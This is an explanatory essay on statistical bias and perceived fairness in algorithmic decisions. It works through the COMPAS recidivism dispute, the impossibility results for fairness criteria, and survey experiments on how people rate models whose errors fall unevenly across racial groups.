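# Perceived fairness and statistical bias: how people judge AI decisions whose errors fall unevenly across groups

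## Error rates, statistical bias and perceived fairness

Courts, banks and employers use algorithms to predict how people will behave, and the mistakes in those predictions often fall more heavily on one racial group than on another. Whether that makes a system biased depends partly on how the mistakes are counted, because a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Perceived fairness, meaning whether people think a system is biased or unfair, is a separate question, which researchers study by describing systems to members of the public and asking for their judgements. Those judgements depend largely on which measure the researchers show them, so this section explains the measures first, and most of that discussion goes back to a single dispute.

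COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Defendants answer a questionnaire about prior arrests, friends, family, work and housing, but not race, and the software turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (44.9%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 White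 ones (23.5%). Among defendants who did reoffend, the tool had rated a larger share of White defendants (47.7%) than Black defendants (28.0%) low risk.

The maker, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, answered in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that its own analysis of the same data showed no racial bias. Later writers often summarise this reply loosely as a claim about accuracy. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, for instance, writes that the company said the predictions were equally accurate for the two groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, identifies the company's test as a comparison of positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend). Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that the company also compared negative predictive value (the share of unflagged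 people who do not reoffend) and the tool's ability to rank people by risk. The company called equal ranking ability "accuracy equity", which probably added to the confusion.

Using "accuracy" loosely makes little difference for COMPAS, because the measures it might refer to are similar across groups. ProPublica's counts give a positive predictive value of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, and an overall accuracy (the share of all predictions that were correct) of 64% and 67%. The tool also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. ProPublica described the 63% and 59% as how often the algorithm "correctly predicted recidivism", which a reader could easily mistake for overall accuracy. But the two measures can differ widely, as they do in the example below, so telling people that a system is "equally accurate" for two groups is different from telling them that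 its flags are equally reliable.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the predictive values, probably making the positive ones too high and the negative ones too low. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

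### The measures on one example

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In A, 500 would reoffend, and in B, 300 would, so the groups' *base rates* (the share who would reoffend) are 50% and 30%. The tool flags 500 people in A, of whom 350 would reoffend, and 300 in B, of whom 210 would. Below, "innocent" defendants are those who would not reoffend.

| Measure | What it is a share of | Group A | Group B |
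|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Reoffenders among everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| False positive rate | Flagged people among the innocent | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (12.9%) |
| False negative rate | Unflagged people among reoffenders | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Positive predictive value | Reoffenders among the flagged | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
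| Accuracy | Correct predictions among everyone | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |
| Share flagged | Flagged people among everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The tool satisfies *predictive parity*, which requires equal positive predictive value across groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. But among people who do not reoffend, those in A are more than twice as likely as those in B to be flagged. The tool is also twelve percentage points less accurate for A. It fails *demographic parity*, which requires equal shares of favourable decisions. If everyone flagged is jailed, 50% of A and 70% of B go free.

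*Calibration* is a property of scores rather than of yes-or-no flags. A score is calibrated across groups if it corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in each, so that Black and White defendants with a 7 reoffend equally often. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS against ProPublica on this ground in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Calibration resembles predictive parity, but as Chouldechova points out, a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cut-off. If the flagged members of one group mostly score 9 or 10 and those of the other mostly score 5 or 6, flags will be right more often in the first group, even though each score corresponds to the same probability in both.

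Most of the confusion in this literature is about which denominator to use. The false positive rate is the number of innocent people flagged divided by the number of innocent people. Dividing the same number by everyone flagged gives one minus the positive predictive value, which is 30% for both groups in the example. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as this second quantity, and under that definition the disparity ProPublica complained about would nearly disappear.

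The labels also depend on what the system predicts. A bail tool predicts reoffending, so the error that jails someone who would not reoffend is a false positive. Some loan studies treat repayment as the outcome to predict, so the error that denies a creditworthy applicant a loan is a false negative. Either can be called a *wrongful denial*, meaning an error that deprives the person judged of a benefit. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a false positive is bad for the offender and a false negative is good. Both of the COMPAS gaps therefore disadvantaged Black defendants.

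### Why the measures conflict

The gap in the example is no accident of the numbers. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN will reoffend, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them (FNR being the false negative rate), which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. If a fraction PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one; at 70%, three wrong for every seven right. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p)N innocent people gives the false positive rate:

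$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For group A, that is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 30%. For group B, it is 3/7 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 12.9%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate.

Chouldechova used this identity to prove that when base rates differ, a tool with equal positive predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and equal false negative rates, unless its flags are never wrong. Putting ProPublica's counts into the formula shows where the COMPAS gap came from. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for White defendants. The base rates in the data, 51% and 39%, account for a factor of 1.63. The tool also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, and its flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants,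 which multiplies it by 0.85. With predictive values this close, the difference in base rates made a gap in at least one kind of error unavoidable, but it did not by itself dictate a gap of this size.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

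The proof starts from calibration, which requires a group's scores to add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Let p be the share of the group who reoffend, x the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Then (1 − p)x + py = p. In group A, where p is 50%, this means x = 1 − y. In group B, where p is 30%, it means x = 3/7 × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool gives every reoffender a score of 1 and everybody else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which shows that even nearly equal figures require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's hunches.

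If the false positive rates are equalised at 20% and the misses stay the same, the tool wrongly flags 100 people in A instead of 150, and 140 in B instead of 90. A flag is then right 78% of the time in A (350 of 450) and 60% of the time in B (210 of 350). A judge who knew this would have good reason to take a flag on someone from A more seriously than a flag on someone from B. Calibration and predictive parity are supposed to make this sort of differential treatment unnecessary.

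One could instead keep the positive predictive values equal and let the miss rates diverge. Chouldechova calculated that lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate in this way would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity and use a different cut-off for each group.

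### One threshold, unequal errors

The tool in the example could be holding A and B to the same standard. Suppose its risk estimates are exactly right. Group A consists of 500 people with a 70% chance of reoffending and 500 with a 30% chance. Group B consists of 300 people with a 70% chance and 700 with a chance of about 13%. The tool flags everyone above 50% in both groups, which produces every number in the table. A has more wrongly flagged people because it has more people at 70%, and three in ten of those people do not reoffend.

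Economists call this *infra-marginality*: error rates differ because groups differ in how risk is distributed among their members, although one threshold applies to all. Discrimination, on the usual economic account, happens at the margin, where a decision-maker detains a person from one group and releases an equally risky person from another. An error rate averages over everybody on one side of the threshold, including people nowhere near it. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a high false positive rate is ambiguous evidence. It may mean that a group faces a stricter threshold, or merely that the group has a higher base rate. (Researchers have since tested whether giving people this explanation changes how they rate a gap.)

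On this view, forcing the rates to match does harm. To reach 20% in both groups by changing who gets a flag, the tool in the example would have to release a third of the flagged people in A, about 167 people with a 70% chance of reoffending, and flag about 57 more people in B whose chance is 13%. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the same calculation for violent reoffending in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes a 25% risk the best threshold for detention. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then be to set thresholds of 17% for White and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text gives the two numbers the other way round, but a lower threshold detains more people, so only this order closes the gap and fits the harms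 they describe.) Some White defendants would go to jail at risks too low to justify it. If violent crime mostly stays within communities, releasing Black defendants who are too dangerous would mostly harm Black neighbourhoods.

They give two further arguments against using the false positive rate to measure how well a system treats a group. First, worse predictions can lower it. They brought the Black rate down to the White one by making the scores distinguish less between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, but by then the scores ranked Black defendants hardly better than chance. Second, worse policing can lower it. Suppose police in the example start arresting members of A for minor drug offences and bring in 250 extra people, whom the tool correctly rates as low risk. The number of wrongly flagged people stays at 150, but the number of innocent people rises to 750, so the false positive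 rate drops from 30% to 20% even though nobody in A is better off.

They argue that calibration does not guarantee fairness either. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away nearly all its creditworthy Black applicants. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

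The argument from infra-marginality depends on accurate risk estimates, and there is reason to doubt them in criminal justice because tools learn from arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but police catch every reoffender in A and only three in five in B. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 30%. A tool that fits those records perfectly will understate the risk in B, and 200 of the 700 people whom an auditor counts as innocent in B will be uncaught reoffenders. The table's figures for A would still hold, but its error rates and positive predictive value for B would be unreliable. Chouldechova raises this as a main limitation of the COMPAS analyses, noting that American police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

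Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the point, and call mislabelled outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. They note that minority drug offenders are more likely to be arrested than White people who commit the same offences. They propose predicting outcomes that are less prone to the problem. The racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches what victims report, and a missed loan payment is exactly what a lender wants to predict. This seems right, but it helps only where such an outcome exists, and ProPublica's main figures covered reoffending of all kinds, not only violent crime. The problem also arises outside policing. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a health-care algorithm that used past spending to measure medical need, and so failed to identify Black patients who needed help.

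A person can accept that the records are accurate and still object because past discrimination produced the difference they show. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that history but deny that it makes the estimates inaccurate or that altering the scores would help. The two sides could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about who should bear the consequences of that discrimination.

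### Is an unequal false positive rate unfair in itself?

ProPublica took it as obvious that unequal error rates amount to discrimination. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, complain that its article gives no clear argument for this. The intuition is that if a Black defendant and a White defendant both stay out of trouble after their arrest, the Black defendant has done nothing to deserve a greater chance of being treated as dangerous.

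Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, takes the intuition seriously because, if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, the impossibility results imply that any prediction about groups with different base rates must be unfair in one way or the other. Long avoids this conclusion by denying that equal false positive rates are necessary or sufficient for procedural fairness.

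Hedden goes further with an example about coins. People in two rooms each hold a coin labeled with its probability of landing heads, and a predictor reads the label and predicts heads whenever the probability is above one half. Suppose one room has ten coins that land heads 90% of the time and ten that land heads 10% of the time, while the other has ten coins at 60% and ten at 40%. Half the tosses in each room should come up heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the expected false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the false negative rates, positive predictive values and accuracy differ just as widely. The predictor ignores which room a person is in, and no predictor could do better, so it is hard to say whom it has wronged. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature and argues that a fair, optimal predictor can violate all of them except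 calibration at the same time. On this view, an unequal rate may still be some evidence of unfairness, but it is never itself what makes a predictor unfair.

The argument is strong for predictors that have access to the true odds, but it is less clear how far it applies to others. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that the coin argument does not apply to most systems in use today, for which some of the criteria might still be necessary. A coin with its odds printed on it is certainly very different from a defendant whose "odds" come from a questionnaire and an arrest record. Hedden also states explicitly that the argument is primarily about predictions, and only secondarily about the decisions people base on them.

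When a prediction leads to a penalty, the false positive rate matters to the people being judged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants get a long sentence and the rest get a short one. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If flagged defendants got twelve months and the rest got none, ProPublica's gap of 21 percentage points would mean that Black defendants who do not reoffend serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants who do not reoffend. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the odds of being flagged by COMPAS are 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

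Other philosophers defend error rates with arguments that the coin example does not obviously refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two. Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a first sign that care is lacking. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening everyone else. Calibration has critics too. According to the encyclopedia, Hu argues that a score calibrated for Black and White people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate, so it cannot be said to "mean the same thing" regardless of group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that nobody takes a lack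 of calibration to entail unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### Statistical bias, perceived bias and perceived fairness

Philosophers and members of the public who disagree about whether uneven error rates are fair mostly agree on what the rates are. It therefore helps to separate three statements that discussions of "biased AI" tend to merge.

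When "the tool is unbiased" is a claim about a table of outcomes, it needs a named measure. The tool in the worked example is statistically unbiased by positive predictive value and false negative rate, but biased by false positive rate, accuracy and demographic parity. Anyone with the data can check this without relying on opinion.

The statement "people call the tool unbiased" describes *perceived bias*, which is how participants answer when a researcher asks them whether a system is biased. Participants may not call a tool unbiased even when it is unbiased by some measure, and they may call a badly skewed tool unbiased, particularly if the researcher never shows them the relevant figures.

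People's judgments about whether a tool is fair, known as *perceived fairness*, need not follow from their judgments about whether it is biased. Someone who accepts the argument from infra-marginality might agree that the example tool is biased against A, in the sense that its errors fall more heavily on A, and still think it fair to apply one threshold to everyone. Someone else might see no bias in a system but call it unfair because it jails people for what they have not yet done, or because nobody can explain how it reached its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this second kind of complaint non-comparative, because the person objects to how the system treats them and would object just as much if it treated everyone else the same way.

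Researchers usually measure perceived fairness with a rating scale. Participants read a short description of a system or decision, often with a chart or a few figures, and rate their agreement with a statement such as "this system is fair" on a five- or seven-point scale. Some studies average the answers to several similar statements to reduce noise. Researchers then compare average ratings between versions of the description that differ in one respect, such as whether the false positive rates are equal. Harrison and colleagues did this in 2020 with models whose errors fell unevenly by race.

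Such averages need careful interpretation. A drop from 4.2 to 3.8 may mean that everyone's rating fell slightly or that a minority became very angry, and it does not show whether people would accept the system. Participants who rate one system alone can compare it only with their own expectations, while those who see two side by side will almost certainly notice the difference. Most importantly, participants are rating a description of the system. A researcher could truthfully tell them that the tool in the example wrongly flags 150 people in A and 90 in B, that it wrongly flags 30% of innocent people in A and 13% in B, or that its flags are right 70% of the time for both groups. There is no reason to expect the same rating for all three descriptions, even though they describe the same tool.

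## Experiments that ask people to rate models with uneven errors

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge models whose flaws differed by race. Participants read that a city wanted a model to help decide which people charged with non-violent offences should get bail. The model would predict whether each defendant would turn up for trial, and defendants it predicted would not turn up would stay in jail. A false positive here is someone who would have turned up but gets no bail.

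Harrison and colleagues showed each participant two models, each with one property that was equal for White and Black defendants and another that was not. For example, one model had equal false positive rates but unequal accuracy, and the other had the reverse. The study used four properties, which make six pairs, and each pair had one version whose inequalities hurt Black defendants and another whose inequalities hurt White defendants. Each participant saw only one of these twelve conditions, with about 42 people in each. Bar charts labelled with percentages showed the figures for each race. Participants rated the models one at a time, then saw them side by side and chose between them.

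| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% and 24% (from COMPAS) | 35% for both (invented) |
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% (invented) | 61% for both (from COMPAS) |
| Share granted bail | 65% and 41% (from COMPAS) | 53% for both (invented) |
| Use of race | Model uses race | Model does not use race |

Half of the numbers come from COMPAS. Harrison and colleagues made up the rest, since nobody knows what COMPAS would look like with its errors equalised. The 61% is lower than the tool's overall accuracy for either race but falls between the two positive predictive values, so Harrison and colleagues probably mistook a positive predictive value for accuracy. This doesn't change what participants were judging, because the survey defined accuracy as the rate of correct predictions, but it does affect what we can conclude about COMPAS from the results.

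### Equal errors or equal accuracy

Most people who had a preference chose equal false positive rates over equal accuracy. In the version that hurt White defendants, 54% would probably or definitely choose the model with equal false positive rates, and 15% the model with equal accuracy. In the version that hurt Black defendants, the figures were 57% and 18%. The rest could not decide. The groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 22 people against 6 in the first version and 25 against 8 in the second.

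Some of this preference may have nothing to do with equality. The model with equal false positive rates had accuracies of 79% and 53%, which average 66%, five points above the other model's 61%. The false positive rates average about 35% in both models, so it also looked like the better predictor, at least to anyone who averaged the bars. However, its 26-point accuracy gap was wider than the other model's 21-point gap in false positive rates. Every participant who faced this choice saw the same figures, so the experiment cannot separate these influences.

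Harrison and colleagues present the choice between equal accuracy and equal false positive rates as one that the impossibility results force on designers. The loose use of "accuracy" is misleading here, because Chouldechova's theorem is about positive predictive value. A tool can have equal accuracy and equal false positive rates whatever the base rates are. Suppose it wrongly flags 35% of the people who would turn up and misses 35% of the people who would not, in both groups. It is then 65% accurate for both. If the base rates differ, its flags will be more reliable for one group than for the other, but participants never saw a figure for that. They chose between two properties that a designer might be able to provide together, though perhaps with worse predictions. Harrison and colleagues suggest that COMPAS caused such controversy partly because it equalised the property people care about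 less. That may be right, but the company's defence rested largely on predictive values, which this experiment did not test.

Participants agreed less on the other pairs. They preferred equal false positive rates to equal shares of bail by 47% to 16% when the inequalities hurt White defendants, but had no significant preference when they hurt Black defendants. They also had no significant preference in any pair that involved the use of race, or in the pair that compared accuracy with bail shares. In each of the nine conditions without a significant result, at least 24% of participants leaned towards each model, and at least 9% "definitely" preferred each.

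In eight of the twelve conditions, a significant majority of participants preferred a human judge to a model, and the other four showed no significant preference. The largest majority, 80.5%, came from people who had just compared equal false positive rates with equal accuracy in the version that hurt White defendants. Most of those who explained their preference for a judge said a judge could consider each case individually. However, participants saw error rates for the models but not for the judge.

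### "Not biased" does not imply "fair"

Before comparing the two models, participants rated each one separately for bias and for fairness. Both questions offered the answers "not at all", "somewhat", "mostly" and "completely", plus "don't know", which the researchers treated as the midpoint of the scale.

Participants rated 24 models, two in each of twelve conditions. Ratings leaned significantly towards "not biased" for 16 models, with between 56% and 74% of participants choosing "not at all biased" or "somewhat biased", and towards "biased" for only one. Yet ratings leaned towards "fair" for only one model and towards "not fair" for six. The model rated fair did not use race and gave bail to more Black than White defendants. Although 81% of participants called it mostly or completely fair, only 44% of the people in that condition preferred a model to a judge.

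Harrison and colleagues also found that 39% of participants had rated at least one model as both little or not biased and little or not fair. This is their main evidence that people separate the two ideas, but the wording of the scales inflates the figure. "Somewhat biased" counts as not biased, while "somewhat fair" counts as not fair. Someone who rates a model as somewhat biased and somewhat fair is therefore counted in the 39% without having distinguished bias from unfairness. The same wording probably helps to explain why ratings leaned towards "not biased" for so many models and towards "fair" for so few.

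The distinction does not depend entirely on that count. The two ratings were strongly related (a rank correlation of −0.51), but the relationship was lopsided. People who called a model biased almost never called it fair. People who called a model "not at all biased" most often called it "completely fair", but some called it only somewhat fair or not fair at all. These lower fairness ratings cannot be explained by people taking "somewhat biased" to mean only slightly biased.

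Some participants explained that a high error rate can be unfair even when it is the same for both races. One wrote that a model was not biased because it mistakenly denied bail equally to White and African-American defendants, but that 35% "still seems like a high error rate". A designer who closes a gap by raising one group's error rate to match the other's could make the model appear unbiased but would not address this objection, which doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

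The same participant described the 35% as a share of all White and African-American defendants, when it was meant to be a share of those who would have turned up for trial. The survey's wording made this mistake easy, because it introduced the chart as the percentage of defendants mistakenly denied bail. If three in ten defendants would have missed their trial, a false positive rate of 35% means wrongly jailing about 25% of all defendants. Some participants who objected to the high error rate may therefore have had a higher rate in mind than the one intended.

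This quotation also casts doubt on one of the published figures. Harrison and colleagues report that "not biased but not fair" answers were most common, at 42.1%, for the model with equal bail shares and unequal false positive rates that hurt White defendants. But the remark they use to illustrate such answers, about 35% for both groups, describes the other model in that pair, which had equal false positive rates. Either the label is reversed or the quotation illustrates a different model from the one with the highest figure. The published numbers are not enough to tell which, so the 42.1% should not be used as evidence about either kind of model. They show only that about four in ten answers for one model in the pair were "not biased but not fair".

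### Does it matter which race the errors hurt?

The only model that participants leaned towards calling biased gave bail to equal shares of each race but had unequal false positive rates that hurt Black defendants. Sixty-nine percent of participants called it mostly or completely biased, compared with 40% when the same inequality hurt White defendants. This difference does not necessarily mean that people mind uneven errors more when Black defendants bear them. Harrison and colleagues encourage this kind of reading elsewhere in the paper by writing that the preference for equal false positives over equal bail shares "disappeared" in the version that hurt Black defendants.

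A result that is significant in one condition and not in another does not show that the conditions differ. Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, complained of seeing this mistake in a leading political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper within a couple of weeks, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as very common. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, an article about teaching statistics, explains it with two imaginary drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds and drug B adds 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 10. The result for A is clearly significant and the result for B is not. But the difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, and its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, because both estimates contribute chance error, so the difference could easily be luck.

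In the bail experiment, the test of whether a model "leans towards biased" compares its ratings with the midpoint of the scale, not with another model's ratings. Testing whether race mattered requires comparing the two versions directly. Harrison and colleagues compared every pair of versions and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

This does not show that race made no difference either. A simple test of 69% against 40%, in groups of 45 and 38 people, gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, which would normally count as significant. But the researchers compared twelve pairs of versions on bias, fairness and usefulness, which is 36 comparisons before counting preferences. If all 36 were independent and race never mattered, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one result like this. What makes the result more suggestive is a second gap of the same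 size, pointing the same way. The model that 81% called fair when it gave bail to more Black defendants got only 51% when it gave bail to more White defendants. Harrison and colleagues think that a more focused study might have found a real difference, and that seems right. (They blame low statistical power on having "roughly 20" people per condition, but 502 people in twelve conditions is about 42 each, which is still not many for this purpose.)

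*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reported an earlier experiment with more participants, which found hints of a similar pattern. Participants read about a loan officer with $50,000 to share between two applicants who each wanted all of it. The applicants had different repayment rates: 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%. Each participant saw one of these pairs and rated three ways of dividing the money from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair). The officer could give everything to the applicant more likely to repay, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, for example, a proportional division gives about $31,800 to the first applicant and $18,200 to the second.

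The first study, with 200 participants, did not mention race. People rated the proportional division above the equal split in all four pairs. They preferred an equal split to giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50%, but had the opposite preference at 90% and 10%. The second study had 1,800 new participants, who were told that one applicant was Black and the other White. Which applicant had the better rate varied. The proportional division was again rated highest overall, whichever applicant had the better rate.

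Race appeared to matter when people judged the other two options. When the applicants' repayment rates were 70% and 40%, people rated an equal split as significantly fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only when the better applicant was White. At 90% and 10%, and at 100% and 20%, they rated giving everything to the better applicant as significantly fairer than an equal split only when that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action. However, they report no direct test of whether ratings differed between the two racial versions, so they rely on the same inference from a result being significant in one version but not the other. The evidence is stronger because the pattern favours the Black applicant at three different pairs of repayment rates and the groups were large, at about 225 people each, but it is still weaker evidence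 of a race effect than the study's conclusion implies.

Harrison and colleagues contrast these findings with their own and suggest that race may matter more when people judge individuals than when they judge groups. That is possible, but the two studies may not disagree, because Saxena and colleagues had about five times as many people in each version and did not run the test that came out negative in the bail experiment.

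*Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of race directly. The researchers recruited 480 people, 40 for each of twelve conditions, to rate the fairness of scholarship rankings on a six-point scale. Each ranking listed eight students, with awards falling from $8,000 for first place to $1,000 for last. Participants could see every student's grade. In half of the conditions the students were Black and White, and in the other half they were "purple" and "yellow", groups that have no history. The researchers also varied the sizes of the groups and how far apart the grades were. Each participant rated seven rankings twice, once with each group having the best grades.

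The researchers designed the rankings to score well or badly on two measures of group fairness. One, NDKL, tests whether each group has its proportional share of places at successive cutoffs down the list, with most weight given to the top. The other, ARP, compares every student in one group with every student in the other and tests whether each group ranks higher equally often. Both adapt demographic parity to rankings. Participants mostly ignored these properties and wanted the students ranked by their grades. With four students in each group, they favoured the grade order even when it put one entire group above the other, which gives the worst possible score on both measures.

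Race made a significant difference in two cases out of 42 (seven rankings in each of the six conditions that named race). In one, six students from one race had better grades than two students from the other, and the ranking followed the grades. 92% of participants rated it in the upper half of the scale when the six were Black, compared with 70% when they were White. In the other, two students had the best grades but the ranking moved them down until neither race came out ahead overall. Only 5% rated this favourably when the two top students were Black, compared with 18% when they were White. Alkhathlan and colleagues write that participants found the ranking acceptable in the White version, but 82% of them rated it in the lower half of the scale. With 40 people in each version, the difference between 5% and 18% is about five people. Swapping the purple and yellow groups made no significant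 difference. The experiment is some evidence that people judge a ranking more kindly when it benefits Black students, but also that this matters far less to them than whether the ranking follows the grades.

These rankings came from a fictional committee, and the grades were taken as given, so there were no prediction errors for participants to judge. The study is still relevant to uneven errors because it showed participants each individual's score, which the bail experiment did not. When they could see these scores, participants accepted very unequal results for groups.

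Larger and more recent work suggests that the effect of race may depend on who is judging. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) described algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged groups, or treated everyone alike, and a fourth whose treatment of the groups was not specified. In a bail scenario, 595 American participants rated both kinds of favouritism about equally badly on average. But a direct comparison showed that non-White participants thought the algorithm favouring marginalised groups was fairer than White participants did. In a hiring scenario, 598 participants on average preferred favouring marginalised groups to favouring privileged ones. These algorithms deliberately favoured one group among people with similar records, which is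 a clearer kind of unequal treatment than a gap in error rates. Still, the result suggests that an average might hide an effect of race if White and non-White participants respond differently. The bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues had too few non-White participants to compare the two groups, since three quarters were White.

### Fairness criteria put into words

A company that wants to reassure job applicants is more likely to write a sentence or two about how its algorithm treats people than to show them a chart of error rates. *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024), a Brookings Institution working paper, tested how people respond to such statements. The 575 participants, all Americans in full-time work, imagined finding a suitable job advert with a notice about algorithms that screen applicants. Every version of the notice promised "inclusive and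 fair recruiting practices" with respect to race, gender and other characteristics.

The control group's notice ended there. The other participants also read one of three promises: that the algorithms were blind to these characteristics, that Black and White applicants had similar chances of an interview (demographic parity), or that *qualified* Black and White applicants had similar chances (equal opportunity). Equal opportunity also means that the company wrongly turns away qualified applicants of both races at similar rates, so it is the closest promise in this experiment to the equal false positive rates in the bail study.

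On a five-point scale of procedural fairness (whether the way of deciding is fair, as opposed to the result), blindness averaged 3.57, equal opportunity 3.39, the control notice 3.35 and demographic parity 3.31. Morse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people saw equal opportunity as *less* fair than the control notice, although its average was slightly higher. They probably reached this conclusion because of how they coded their regression. They gave the control group a value of −1 on each of the three variables that stood for the other notices, so each coefficient measures the difference between a notice and the average of all four groups. The high score for blindness raises that average, so equal opportunity can fall below it without falling below the control group. A direct comparison of averages does show blindness ahead of the control notice, by a modest fifth of a point or so.

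The low scores for demographic parity and equal opportunity are hard to interpret, because participants may not have noticed the promises. When asked whether the algorithms ensured equal outcomes, people who had read the promise of demographic parity averaged 3.68 out of 5 and the control group averaged 3.45, which was not a significant difference. On the corresponding question about equal opportunity, the averages were 3.85 and 3.64. Many people in the control group apparently took a general promise of fairness to include these things already. Only the promise of blindness clearly changed what participants believed about the algorithm (3.93 against 2.74). The experiment therefore shows that announcing blindness makes a small difference to perceived fairness, but it does not show whether people would value equal rates of wrongful denial if they understood that a company was offering them.

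Nothing in the notice suggested that blindness might have a drawback, either. In the bail experiment, choosing a model that ignored race meant accepting unequal accuracy, errors or bail shares, and participants showed no significant preference either way. A few doubted that a model with unequal results could be ignoring race. Their doubt was reasonable, because other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for race.

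### What people are rating when they rate a summary

Experiments like these are good at showing which of two inequalities people mind more when they are told about both. They also show how divided people are, which an average rating would hide. In the bail study, 85% of participants gave at least one of their two models the highest or lowest possible fairness rating.

When people prefer false positive rates of 35% for both groups to rates of 45% for one and 24% for the other, it is hard to tell whether they dislike the gap or dislike any group facing 45%. An experiment could separate these motives by comparing the unequal rates with, for example, 45% for both groups. Someone who cares only about the gap should prefer the equal rates, even though they are worse for one group and no better for the other. Harrison and colleagues did not offer such a comparison, so their evidence that the overall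 level of error matters comes from people's free-text responses.

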